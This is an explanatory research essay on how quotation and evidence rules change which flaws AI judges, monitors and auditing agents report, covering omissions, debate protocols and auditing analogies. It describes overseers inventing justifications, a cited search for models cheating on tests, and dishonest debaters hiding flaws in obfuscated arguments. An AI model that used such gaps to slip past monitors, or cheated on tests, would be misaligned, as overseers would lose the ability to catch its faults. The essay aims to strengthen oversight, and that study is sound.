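# How evidence requirements affect which flaws AI overseers report

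## Why AI overseers are asked to quote, and the kinds of flaw at issue

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, monitors, reviews or audits the output or conduct of another AI system. Companies use overseers to review AI-written code, monitor AI agents and test new models for dangerous behaviour. Developers often impose an evidence requirement, which means that each finding must come with a quotation, a citation or some other support that a person can check. The requirement is meant to keep out false findings, but it may also keep out true ones that are hard to quote, such as an agent's failure to take a step it should have taken. If so, a report with no findings would be weaker evidence that there are no flaws than its readers suppose.

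### Judges, monitors, critics and auditing agents

AI overseers are used because there is too much for people to read. Researchers ran AI agents through 6,390 task attempts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes forty minutes to read, and a thousand of them take about four months of full-time work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025), could not read every transcript by hand when it searched its own tests for cheating by the models under test, so it used a panel of language models. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

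A judge reads a finished output or transcript and scores it or lists its faults. It is usually a general language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "scanner" for any automated search through an AI system's records, including plain text matching without a model.

A monitor scores how suspicious an agent's behavior is, often while the agent is still working. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a model and a prompt. The model receives the agent's visible actions but not its private reasoning, writes an analysis, and then gives a score from 1 to 10.

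A critic writes out what is wrong with a piece of work, most often code. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, in 2024, and the company's current code reviewer draws on that research.

Besides reading, an auditing agent talks to the system under test or uses tools on it before it reports, so it can find behaviour that no existing transcript contains.

### Invented findings and the cost of checking them

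Overseers report faults that do not exist. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models 114 pairs of small hardware designs written as code, with one correct design and one buggy design in each pair. The models judged each design separately against its specification. They rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Some rejections were based on timing or coding style requirements that were not in the specification.

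Models sometimes gave a false reason for a correct verdict. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases where a model correctly called a design buggy. In 94% of them the explanation named the real defect, but a human check confirmed that 48 explanations described a defect the design did not have. The weaker models did much worse at this than the stronger ones. The best reviewers rejected under 2% of correct designs, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a similar tendency to reject correct code in ordinary software, with explanations that may not justify the verdict.

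AI overseers can also accept flawed work for invented reasons. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real legal citations and changed only the page number, so that the cited page usually no longer supported the claim. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted such a citation, it claimed in about two-thirds of its explanations that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not on it. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably be reassured and miss a problem that is obvious from the page itself.

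A judge may also settle on a verdict for an irrelevant reason and then produce an explanation to fit. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most trials, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the text gave no reason to prefer either. The researchers attached false labels stating which summary came from a language model and which from an older extraction program, collected the verdict, and then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases.

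The researchers then required the judges to write notes with exact quotations before scoring. The judges could not edit these notes afterward and had to score from them alone. The share of changed verdicts fell to between 5 and 22%. It stayed at 76 to 82% when the judges used the same four criteria without locked quotations, so the criteria alone do not account for the drop. This is fairly direct support for asking judges to quote before they decide, though the study covered only summarization and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it reported no confidence intervals.

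Quotation also saves the reader's time. A person can look up a quoted line in seconds, against forty minutes for a long transcript. Trębacz and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula for whether a code reviewer should report a possible bug. In shortened notation, the value of reporting it is

$$p \times S - V - (1-p) \times F$$

where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is what a correct finding saves, *V* is the cost for a human to verify it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose a real finding saves an hour and a false one wastes ten minutes on top of the checking. If checking means reading the whole transcript for forty minutes, the overseer should speak up only when it is at least 71% sure. If a quotation cuts the checking to one minute, 16% is enough.

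Those minutes are made up, but the effect generally runs in this direction. Quotations make more of the doubtful findings worth reporting, but only for flaws that a quotation can show. A reviewer tuned to respect its readers' time would therefore lean toward quotable flaws even without a rule about quoting. Trębacz and colleagues tuned their reviewer in roughly this way, accepting somewhat lower coverage of real bugs in return for comments that developers trust.

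Unsupported reports have already done damage in practice. The software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5% (*Refute-or-Promote*, 2026). Having a person check the findings helps. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that in early work on critics, a human and a model together reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

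### How strict the requirement can be

Some overseers are not required to give evidence. The monitor in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) writes out its reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100, but it does not have to identify a particular step. Designers who do want evidence have asked for it in four ways, listed here from mildest to strictest.

The mildest requirement is that the overseer cite evidence alongside a score. CAISI's reviewers return a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Petri's *Scorer*, the judge in an open-source auditing tool, similarly adds quotations to its scores. The score is the verdict, and the citation helps a person find the relevant passage. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes functions that make this easier by numbering the messages before the judge reads them, then linking each number in its answer back to the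 original message.

A stricter design requires a quotation in every finding. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by AI legal agents, gives its judges a form with an evidence field, where they must quote the original content and state the error in a single sentence. Code reviewers more often have to give a location than a quotation. The output format in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run their own AI reviewer, requires a file name and line range for every finding.

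An evidence gate goes further and rejects any finding whose support fails a check. In OpenAI's guide, the reviewer's prompt includes a warning that comments with wrong line numbers "will be rejected". Zhang and colleagues built a different kind of gate into ARGUS, an auditor of economics papers (*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, 2026). ARGUS answers "unknown" when it retrieves no relevant passage.

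*GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, used a program to check that each quotation appeared in the statute, and removed questions whose quotations failed. A search for the exact string would have marked many good quotations as fabricated, because the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one sub-paragraph that applied and skipped the text between. *GRACE* therefore accepted a quotation made of separate fragments as long as every fragment was in the statute. An overseer that has to show a conflict between two distant passages also needs to be allowed to quote separate fragments.

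The strictest requirement is an executable demonstration, meaning a test or working attack that triggers the flaw. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case that shows why this is useful. More than 80 AI agents, some of them explicitly told to find holes in the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The agents' agreement had added no evidence, since they all found the same story plausible.

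### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose an online grocer runs an AI shopping assistant, and an AI judge reads its chats with customers.

A *local flaw* is one that a single short passage is enough to show. For example, in one chat the product page lists a price of $6.40, and in the next line the assistant tells the customer $4.60. The judge only needs to quote those two lines.

In another chat, the customer and the assistant agree on oat milk, but three turns later the assistant orders almond milk. This is a *distributed flaw*, because each passage is fine on its own and the mistake shows only when the two are compared. The judge can still document it, but it has to connect the two passages, quote both, and add a sentence on why they conflict. If the assistant had written "you asked for oat milk, so I have ordered almond milk", the same mistake would have been local.

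The assistant also slightly prefers one brand of pasta. When two brands suit the customer equally well, it recommends the favoured one 54% of the time. In twenty chats that is about eleven recommendations against nine, which could easily be chance. In 4,000 chats it is 2,160 against 1,840, a gap that an assistant with no preference would almost never produce. Any single recommendation the judge might quote is a good one. The preference is an *emergent flaw*, meaning one that is visible only in the pattern over many outputs or many interacting systems.

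Finally, the grocer's policy requires the assistant to ask about allergies before a customer's first food order, and in some chats it never asks. This is an *absence flaw*, or omission, because something required is missing. The judge can quote the policy but not the missing question, and only the entire chat can fully prove that the assistant never asked. The opposite is a *commission flaw*, where something wrong is present, such as the false price.

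The *structural flaws* are distributed, emergent and absence flaws. People who analyse AI logs already use a similar division. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message, in a whole transcript and in a population of transcripts, which correspond roughly to local, distributed and emergent flaws. Absence has no level of its own in that scheme, because an item can be missing from a message, a chat or a year of chats.

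### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real flaws that an overseer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. A false alarm is a report of a flaw where there is none. The grocer's judge shows how these measures can differ. Suppose a batch of 100 chats contains 20 real flaws, and the judge reads the batch twice, once free to report anything and once required to include a quotation with every finding. All the numbers are invented.

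| | Real flaws | Reported without the rule | Reported with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price (local) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Order differs from what was agreed (distributed) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Allergy question never asked (absence) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms | – | 8 | 2 |

Without the rule, the judge makes 24 reports, of which 16 are real, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. With the rule, it makes 12 reports, of which 10 are real, so precision rises to 83% and recall falls to 50%. The fall in recall comes entirely from structural flaws, where recall drops from 70% to 10%, while recall on local flaws stays at 90%. An evaluation that reports only overall recall, or that plants only local flaws, cannot reveal the drop on structural flaws.

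Real overseers show some tradeoff between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, whatever the evidence rule. On court opinions, Verma found that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of valid citations but caught just 36.5% of those with a wrong page, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and flagged 34.9% of the valid ones. These false-alarm rates are shares of the valid citations. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be much lower than they suggest when flaws are rare. If one chat in a thousand has a flaw, an overseer that flags 4% of sound chats raises about 40 false alarms for every flawed chat. This is why designers of monitors, whose alerts go to more expensive reviewers, care so much about the false-alarm rate.

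### Three possible causes of a bias toward local flaws

Imagine that the judge's report on the 100 chats lists wrong prices and does not mention allergies. At least three things could have happened.

The evidence rule may have suppressed the finding. If so, the judge detected that the assistant never asked, but either the judge left this out because it had no line to quote, or a gate deleted it afterwards.

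The model may have missed the omission altogether. Looking for errors in a chat is different from checking that every step a policy requires took place, and a model could be poor at the second task even if it weren't required to quote evidence.

The report format or the pipeline may also have had no place for the finding. OpenAI's code-review format allows each finding one file and one range of lines. This doesn't suit a missing safety check, which has no lines, or a conflict between two files, which has two sets of them. The reviewer can describe either flaw in the free text of a comment, but it must attach the comment to one location or else use the general explanation at the end of the review. Pipelines can be more restrictive than report formats. A judge that receives one chat at a time will never find the grocer's brand preference, whether or not it has to quote, because no step counts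 recommendations across chats. Discarding low-confidence findings can have a similar effect if structural flaws tend to get lower confidence.

All three causes produce the same report. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, either by dropping the quotation rule while keeping the model and the form, or by keeping the rule and adding a field for findings about the whole chat. If removing only the rule makes the allergy finding appear, the rule was suppressing it. If the judge still doesn't report it with no quotation rule, a suitable field, and access to the full chat and policy, the weakness is probably in the model.

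## What a quotation can prove and what it cannot

A short quotation can prove that something is in a record, but it can't prove that something is absent. The line in which the grocer's assistant misstates a price is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that lets a third party confirm a finding without redoing the search. Claims that something is absent generally have no witness, but a single quotation can refute them. For example, a manager can overturn the finding that the assistant never asked about allergies by quoting the line where it asked.

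The claim that nothing required is missing is also about the whole record. If the grocer's policy lists six required steps, an overseer can support that claim with six quotations, one for each step. But often nobody has written such a list. For example, quotations from an answer about a drug can't show that the answer mentions every side effect that matters, because they can't show which side effects belong in it.

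### Why omissions are "witness-poor"

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, made this argument precise for a related case. They studied language models that write answer keys and test suites, which other systems use to define a correct answer. A key can list an unacceptable answer or leave out an acceptable one. Chen and colleagues call the omissions "witness-poor".

Suppose a question has 100 candidate answers and the answer key lists 8 of them as acceptable. A reviewer can name any candidate and learn, without error, whether it is acceptable. The reviewer needs only 8 queries to find every wrong entry in the key. But with 91 queries in total, the reviewer can't certify that the key is complete, because at least one of the 92 unlisted candidates stays unchecked and could be acceptable.

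Let $V$ be the set of all candidates, $S^*$ the acceptable ones and $\hat{S}$ the ones in the key. Suppose a reviewer has fewer queries than there are candidates outside $\hat{S}$, and doesn't know how many answers $S^*$ contains or which categories they must cover. Then, by Chen and colleagues' Observation 2, there are always two possible versions of $S^*$ that agree on everything the reviewer checked and differ on something it didn't.

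This limit on certifying completeness applies to people as much as to language models. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that reviewers can still notice omissions. A reviewer who happens to think of a missing answer can confirm it with one query. If reviewers learn that there are ten acceptable answers, they know that a key of eight is too short, though not which answers are missing.

Observation 2 doesn't apply to the grocer's allergy question, because the policy names the missing item, so the judge doesn't have to think of it, and a 40-turn chat is short enough to read in full. It applies better to open-ended work, such as checking whether a safety plan considers every way a system could fail. Even there, the difficulty it describes in finding omissions would remain if the reviewer didn't have to give evidence, so it can't show that evidence rules cause overseers to miss omissions.

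Chen and colleagues point out that a review which only deletes entries can raise the precision of an answer key but never its recall. Say a key has ten entries, eight of them right, and there are twelve acceptable answers. Deleting the two wrong entries raises precision from 80% to 100%, while recall stays at 67%. An evidence gate also only deletes findings, so it can't add a true one to an overseer's report unless the prospect of the check makes the overseer read more carefully. It lowers recall whenever it deletes a true finding.

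### Counting the passages a finding needs

A simple model helps show which findings a quotation rule puts at risk. A finding passes *rule k* if at most *k* passages from the record, plus a stated norm such as a line of the grocer's policy, can establish it. The four flaws in the grocer's chats need very different values of *k*.

| Finding | Passages needed |
|---|---|
| The assistant misstates a price | 1 |
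| The assistant orders almond milk after agreeing on oat milk | 2, or every turn from the agreement to the order |
| The assistant never asks about allergies | Every turn before the first food order |
| The assistant favours one brand of pasta | Hundreds of chats, including those where it recommended the other brand |

The milk order has two values because a distributed flaw can include an unstated absence claim. The judge can make a good case by quoting the agreement and the order together, but only if the customer didn't switch to almond milk in between. A strict checker would also want to see the intervening turns. Most readers would probably accept the two quotations and leave it to anyone defending the assistant to quote the change of mind, if there was one.

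A higher *k* allows more findings but also gives the overseer more combinations to consider. A 40-turn conversation has 40 single turns, 780 pairs of turns and 9,880 triples. A 400-turn agent transcript has 79,800 pairs and more than ten million triples. A capable model doesn't need to check each combination, because it can read the almond milk order and recall what the customer wanted. But more combinations also create more chances of a false alarm. If one in a thousand consistent pairs looks like a contradiction, a 40-turn conversation produces 0.78 false alarms on average, compared with 0.04 from single turns at the same error rate. So a designer who wants few false alarms has a good reason to keep *k* at 1.

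No practical value of *k* helps in the pasta example. Suppose the preference is stronger than before, and the assistant recommends the favoured brand in 58% of 1,000 chats, compared with an expected 50% for an unbiased assistant. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is about five standard errors from 50%, which would almost never happen by chance. But any one chat recommending the favoured brand is weak evidence of bias, because the biased assistant is only 1.16 times as likely as an unbiased one to produce it (0.58 divided by 0.50).

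Quoting more of these chats doesn't help if the overseer chooses which ones to quote, because an unbiased assistant would also produce about 500 of them. The full tally does provide evidence. If the chats are independent, a split of 580 to 420 is about 380,000 times as likely with a 58% preference as with no preference.

### Measuring what the rule itself removes

The model predicts that a single-passage rule costs more recall on structural flaws than on local ones. To test this, an experimenter can run the same overseer with and without the rule and compare the two losses. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be recall on structural flaws without and with the rule, and let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the same for local flaws. The effect to measure is the interaction:

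$$(S_0 - S_1) - (L_0 - L_1)$$

In an example with invented figures, the rule cuts recall on structural flaws from 40% to 20%, and on local flaws from 80% to 76%. The losses are 20 and 4 points, so the interaction is 16 points.

With the rule in place, the overseer finds 76% of local flaws and 20% of structural ones, a gap of 56 points. The gap was already 40 points without the rule, so the rule added 16. The other 40 reflect the model's own weakness, or a format or pipeline that was the same in both runs.

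The interaction, which is the drop in structural recall minus the drop in local recall, can mislead when a model finds very few structural flaws even without the rule, because recall on those flaws can't fall far. Suppose the rule lowers recall from 10% to 5% on structural flaws and from 80% to 70% on local ones. The interaction is then minus 5 percentage points, which suggests that the rule reduced detection of local flaws more, even though it removed half of the structural findings and only an eighth of the local ones. A good experiment would report all four recall figures.

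The test would also need many flaws. With 100 flaws in each of the four groups, and a different set in each, the standard error on the 16-point interaction is about 9 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to about 4 points. Testing the same flaws with and without the rule would usually reduce it further.

Even a clear interaction might come from caution rather than the need to quote. A judge asked for evidence may become more cautious and drop the findings it is least confident in, which may be mostly structural. One control is to give the judge an instruction that doesn't mention quotations, such as to report only what it is at least 90% sure of. If that produces the same interaction, caution is the likely cause.

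### Knowing that an argument fails without knowing where

In these examples, the overseer knows what the flaw is but has trouble quoting it. Research on AI debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, describes a critic who instead knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In the recursive version, one debater splits its argument into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge never has to read the whole argument, but the opponent has to locate a flaw, much as an overseer does under a single-passage evidence rule.

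*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which this failed. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to reliably tell which. If the debaters keep splitting the ranges, almost every range that the judge might check is free of factors.

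The flaw in this argument is local, since one factor would be enough to expose it, but the honest debater can't find that factor. A rule that critics must name the faulty step would therefore let the false argument stand. The judge can't take the critic's word either, because a dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument has a flaw somewhere, and the two situations look nearly the same to the judge.

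Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor means little because factoring is hard. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, because they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

Barnes and Christiano also ran into a simpler problem. A dishonest debater would make several claims that were each true but together misled the judge. The opponent had to choose one claim to attack, and none was false, so the format gave the opponent no way to challenge this distributed flaw. Barnes and Christiano solved the problem by adding a question about the round as a whole: which answer was better, given everything both debaters had put forward?

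*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscation by changing the critic's job. The prover, Alice, splits her argument into claims, and the critic, Bob, estimates the probability that each one is true instead of having to name a flaw. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim into further claims. In the final round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns points in proportion to the inconsistencies she exposes in his probabilities, provided she gets the direction right, and Bob loses the same number of points.

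Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again at the next level, his estimate will be off by at most 1 point, so he loses very little by not knowing where the flaw is.

This protection can make honest provers lose the debate. Bob can also give low probabilities to the claims in a correct argument, so Alice needs an argument that tolerates some doubt about its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. An argument with a smaller ρ tolerates more doubt. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies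 support it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10.

With *d* rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer every claim has an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The protocol rejects a correct argument if she has no stable way to make it.

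Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that can hold her score down with computing effort that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as comparable to hers. The bound on his effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find that strategy. In July 2026, the researchers revised the definition of stability to correct an error in their original main theorem.

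An overseer could use this idea by attaching a probability to a flaw it can't locate, as in "70% likely that this module mishandles dates". Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example from code review, where estimating which parts are likely to have bugs is often easier than finding the bugs. If Bob, the reviewer, has doubts, he can then make Alice, the author, supply more tests. This shifts some of the burden of proof from the critic to the author, which seems reasonable when the author is an AI system that can write tests with little effort.

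### Evidence that can carry a structural finding

The best reply to the witness argument is that evidence doesn't have to be a single quotation. An overseer can document each kind of structural flaw in a form that someone else can check, though some forms take more work.

When a flaw is spread across two passages, the overseer can quote both and identify the turns in between that it read without finding a change of plan. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano's rules for debate let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, then quote its answers to the judge to show that they were inconsistent.

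To report an omission, the overseer can quote the norm and attach a log of a search that found nothing. The log might show that the overseer read turns 1 to 40 and looked for questions about allergies, intolerances or foods to avoid. This proves that a search took place, but not that it would have found such a question if there had been one. For example, a keyword search for "allergy" would miss "Is there anything you can't eat?"

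An empty search is weaker evidence of an omission when the search often misses text that is there. Suppose the assistant skips the allergy question in 100 of 1,000 chats. If the search misses the question in 5% of the other 900, it also comes back empty for 45 chats where the assistant did ask, so 69% of the empty searches are real omissions. If it misses 1%, the figure rises to 92%. The overseer should therefore also run the search on chats known to contain the question and report how many it finds.

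For an emergent flaw, the evidence is a count, the total number of cases, how the overseer selected them, and the rule it used to classify them. If the cases are 1,000 chats, a person can then check the count by reclassifying a random 50 instead of reading them all.

Financial auditors already work with evidence like this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, gives an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor can project this to $60,000 for the whole population, then compare the total with the largest misstatement the auditor can accept.

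Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, auditors may select items because they look suspicious, but they can't project the results to the rest. Under the same restriction, an overseer couldn't present ten hand-picked pasta recommendations as proof of a preference.

### How auditors test for what is missing

Auditors also have long experience with omissions. A company can mislead investors by recording sales that never happened or by leaving debts out of its accounts. *AS 1105* covers these under two of its five categories. *Existence or occurrence* means that the assets, debts and transactions in the accounts are real, and *completeness* means that everything that belongs in the accounts is there. The relevance of a piece of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

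Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. They test existence by *vouching*, which means working back from an entry in the accounts to the documents that support it, and completeness by *tracing*, which means working forward from the source documents to the accounts (AccountingTools, *Tracing definition*).

Suppose a company ships 500 orders but records only 480 sales. An auditor who checks all 480 recorded sales against shipping documents will find a document for each one but miss the other 20 sales, because they aren't on the list. An auditor who starts from 60 randomly chosen shipping documents has about a 93% chance of picking at least one for a sale that the company didn't record.

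The PCAOB makes the same point in its sampling standard. Auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, so they have to sample from a source that includes the missing items. That source could be shipping documents for unrecorded sales, or payments made after the end of the period for unrecorded purchases. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill adds that auditors can test for unrecorded debts by writing to suppliers, even when the company's books show that it owes them little or nothing.

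A separate heading for completeness doesn't guarantee that auditors test it well. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reviews its members' audit work. Its December 2023 *Audit monitoring reviews* listed common deficiencies in completeness testing. Some auditors had drawn their sales samples from the accounts instead of from the original documents. Others had checked only that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which ACCA described as "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count". That check can reveal a missing invoice, but not a sale that was never invoiced. ACCA also found auditors dismissing small items one at a time without considering their cumulative effect, much as an overseer can miss an emergent flaw. ACCA didn't report how common each fault was, so the list shows only that trained people with explicit standards still tend to test what has been recorded instead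 of looking for what is missing.

The grocer could copy the auditors' method. It would list every customer's first food order from the order database and have the judge look for an allergy question before each one, rather than give the judge a chat and ask what is wrong with it. For each order, the judge would either quote the question or record that it found none. The database matters because it is independent of the assistant's account. The PCAOB likewise treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it. If an AI agent writes its own activity log, any action it leaves out will also be missing from samples drawn from that log.

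The method works less well when no independent source contains what was omitted. A warehouse's shipping documents can show sales that the accounts omit, but there is no existing record of the risks that an AI research assistant should have thought of. Someone has to write that list first, and Observation 2 applies to the list itself.

### Which evidence rules the argument reaches

The witness argument counts against rules that require one passage to establish the whole finding, not against evidence as such. A stricter rule isn't always worse for structural flaws. An executable demonstration is the strictest form of evidence in common use, yet it can prove some omissions very well. If a program doesn't check for negative quantities, a test can order minus three cartons of milk and show that the program accepts the order. A test like this can't demonstrate that a manual is missing a warning.

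The design of the report matters as much as its strictness. CAISI's reviewers can cite several message numbers, which makes it easier to document a conflict between distant passages than OpenAI's single range of lines does. The economics auditor ARGUS has more trouble with omissions because it answers "unknown" when it retrieves no relevant passage. If a paper never defends an assumption that its conclusion depends on, there may be nothing to retrieve, and "unknown" could mean either that the defense is missing or that the search failed.

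Whether a judge can report an omission also depends on what the gate checks. Some gates confirm only that a quotation appears in the source. A judge can get an omission past such a gate by quoting the customer's first order and adding that no allergy question came before it. A gate that requires the quotation alone to prove the finding would reject the same report. That rejection would be correct under the gate's rule, even though the finding is true.

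Logic can show which findings a given rule can block, but not how many an overseer would actually lose. A resourceful model may find a passage to attach to almost any finding. A more literal model may take an instruction to quote as an instruction to look only for faults it can quote, and fail to report an omission that the rule would have accepted.

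## Experiments that add or remove an evidence requirement

No published study appears to have tested the same overseer with and without a verbatim-quotation rule on both local and structural flaws. The closest experiments require a citation for each complaint, block a judgement when a search finds no relevant passage, or discard findings that fail a check. They suggest that a mild citation rule does very little to reduce detection of local errors. In one small test, a strict evidence gate kept an auditor from reporting omissions that the same model caught without it.

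### A citation for every complaint

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) came closest to testing a citation rule directly. It used RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages. Human annotators had marked the errors in these answers. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 166 of the answers alongside their sources and listed the errors it found. In one version of the test, the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall from 0.927 to 0.922.

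The judge therefore missed about one more real error in 200 and raised 14% fewer false alarms, which seems like a good trade. But this was a single run with one judge, and the numbering may have helped even without the citation rule, by making the source easier to search.

The test also couldn't have shown a loss on structural flaws, because every error in RAGTruth is a marked passage. The judge also needed very little of the source to find these errors. When it saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall. In one RAGTruth answer, an assistant said the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Citing that passage is enough to prove the error.

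Kumar and colleagues also found that a complaint can quote text that overlaps an error without pointing out the error. In a larger sample of 400 answers with 562 marked errors, they compared a judge given the sources with a "blind" judge given only the answers. They scored both judges first by whether the text quoted in a complaint overlapped a marked error, and then by whether a small language model classified the complaint as pointing to the error.

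| | Errors found, by overlap | Errors found, if the complaint must identify the error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the source | 95% | 65% |
| Judge with the source | 92% | 91% |

The blind judge looks slightly better than the judge that could check the facts when they are scored by overlap alone, because it quoted heavily. In a related test, blind judges flagged 73 to 80% of the text in answers that had no errors. A gate that only checks whether a quotation is genuine would accept many of these complaints. An experiment on quotation rules that scored findings by overlap could also miss a drop in recall.

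Designers can also reduce false alarms by telling the judge what counts as a defect. In the same set of experiments, Kumar and colleagues estimated that a list of typed requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 0.48 for the citation rule. The judge in the citation test already had that list, so the 0.48 was a further reduction.

### A gate that needs a relevant passage

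Zhang and colleagues tested a much stricter rule in ARGUS, their auditor of economics papers. ARGUS reads studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that had the policy with changes in places that didn't. This method depends on several assumptions, for example that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. ARGUS checks whether a paper reports adequate evidence on eleven such points. It takes each point in turn and follows these steps:

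1. A program searches the paper for terms connected with the point, such as "pre-trend" or "event study", and keeps up to four of the best-matching sections or captions.
2. GPT-4o reads the beginning of each passage and labels its relevance as high, partial or none.
3. If every label is "none", ARGUS records "unknown" and goes on to the next point.
4. Otherwise, GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and rates the risk as low, medium or high, citing the evidence for its rating.

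The risk-rating prompt instructs the model to treat missing evidence as high risk, and it includes wording for when the search found no evidence. But if the search finds nothing relevant, ARGUS stops before the model gets that prompt, so that wording is never used.

To test ARGUS, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short artificial study that reported supporting evidence on all 11 points, then planted one flaw at a time. For an omission, they deleted the section, figure or table that held the evidence. For a commission, they rewrote a section to describe a flawed method. ARGUS detected a flaw if it rated the affected point as medium or high risk. The first set had 11 flaws, and a larger set had 22 commissions and 11 omissions. They ran the same tests on versions of ARGUS without the gate.

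| Version of the auditor | Detection, 11 flaws | Detection, 33 flaws | False-alarm rate, 33 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all points, whole paper | 0.818 | 0.727 | 0.00 |
| One prompt per point, whole paper | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.00 |
| ARGUS, with search and gate | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.09 |
| One prompt per point, target section only, no gate | – | 0.909 | 0.21 |

ARGUS missed three of the first eleven flaws, and all three were omissions. In the larger set, it detected 89% of commissions and 45% of omissions. Every omission it missed, in both sets, ended as "unknown" at the gate.

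The most informative comparison is between ARGUS and the version that used one prompt per point and gave the model the whole paper. Both used GPT-4o and the same wording for the risk rating, and differed only in how much of the paper the model read. With the whole paper, GPT-4o caught all of the first eleven flaws, including the three omissions. So the model could recognise those omissions, but the search and gate prevented it from reporting them.

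Each prompt named the evidence a credible paper would report, which probably helped. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), judges with no evidence requirement performed near chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes. The paper suggests that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

The version that read only the target section caught every omission and 86% of the commissions. The gate's effect is about 58 percentage points on the interaction measure, which subtracts the loss on local flaws from the loss on structural ones. That figure exaggerates what the model can do. When the flaw was an omission, the target section was empty and the model was instructed to rate missing evidence as high risk, so detection was almost automatic. In a real paper, someone would first have to establish that the section was missing.

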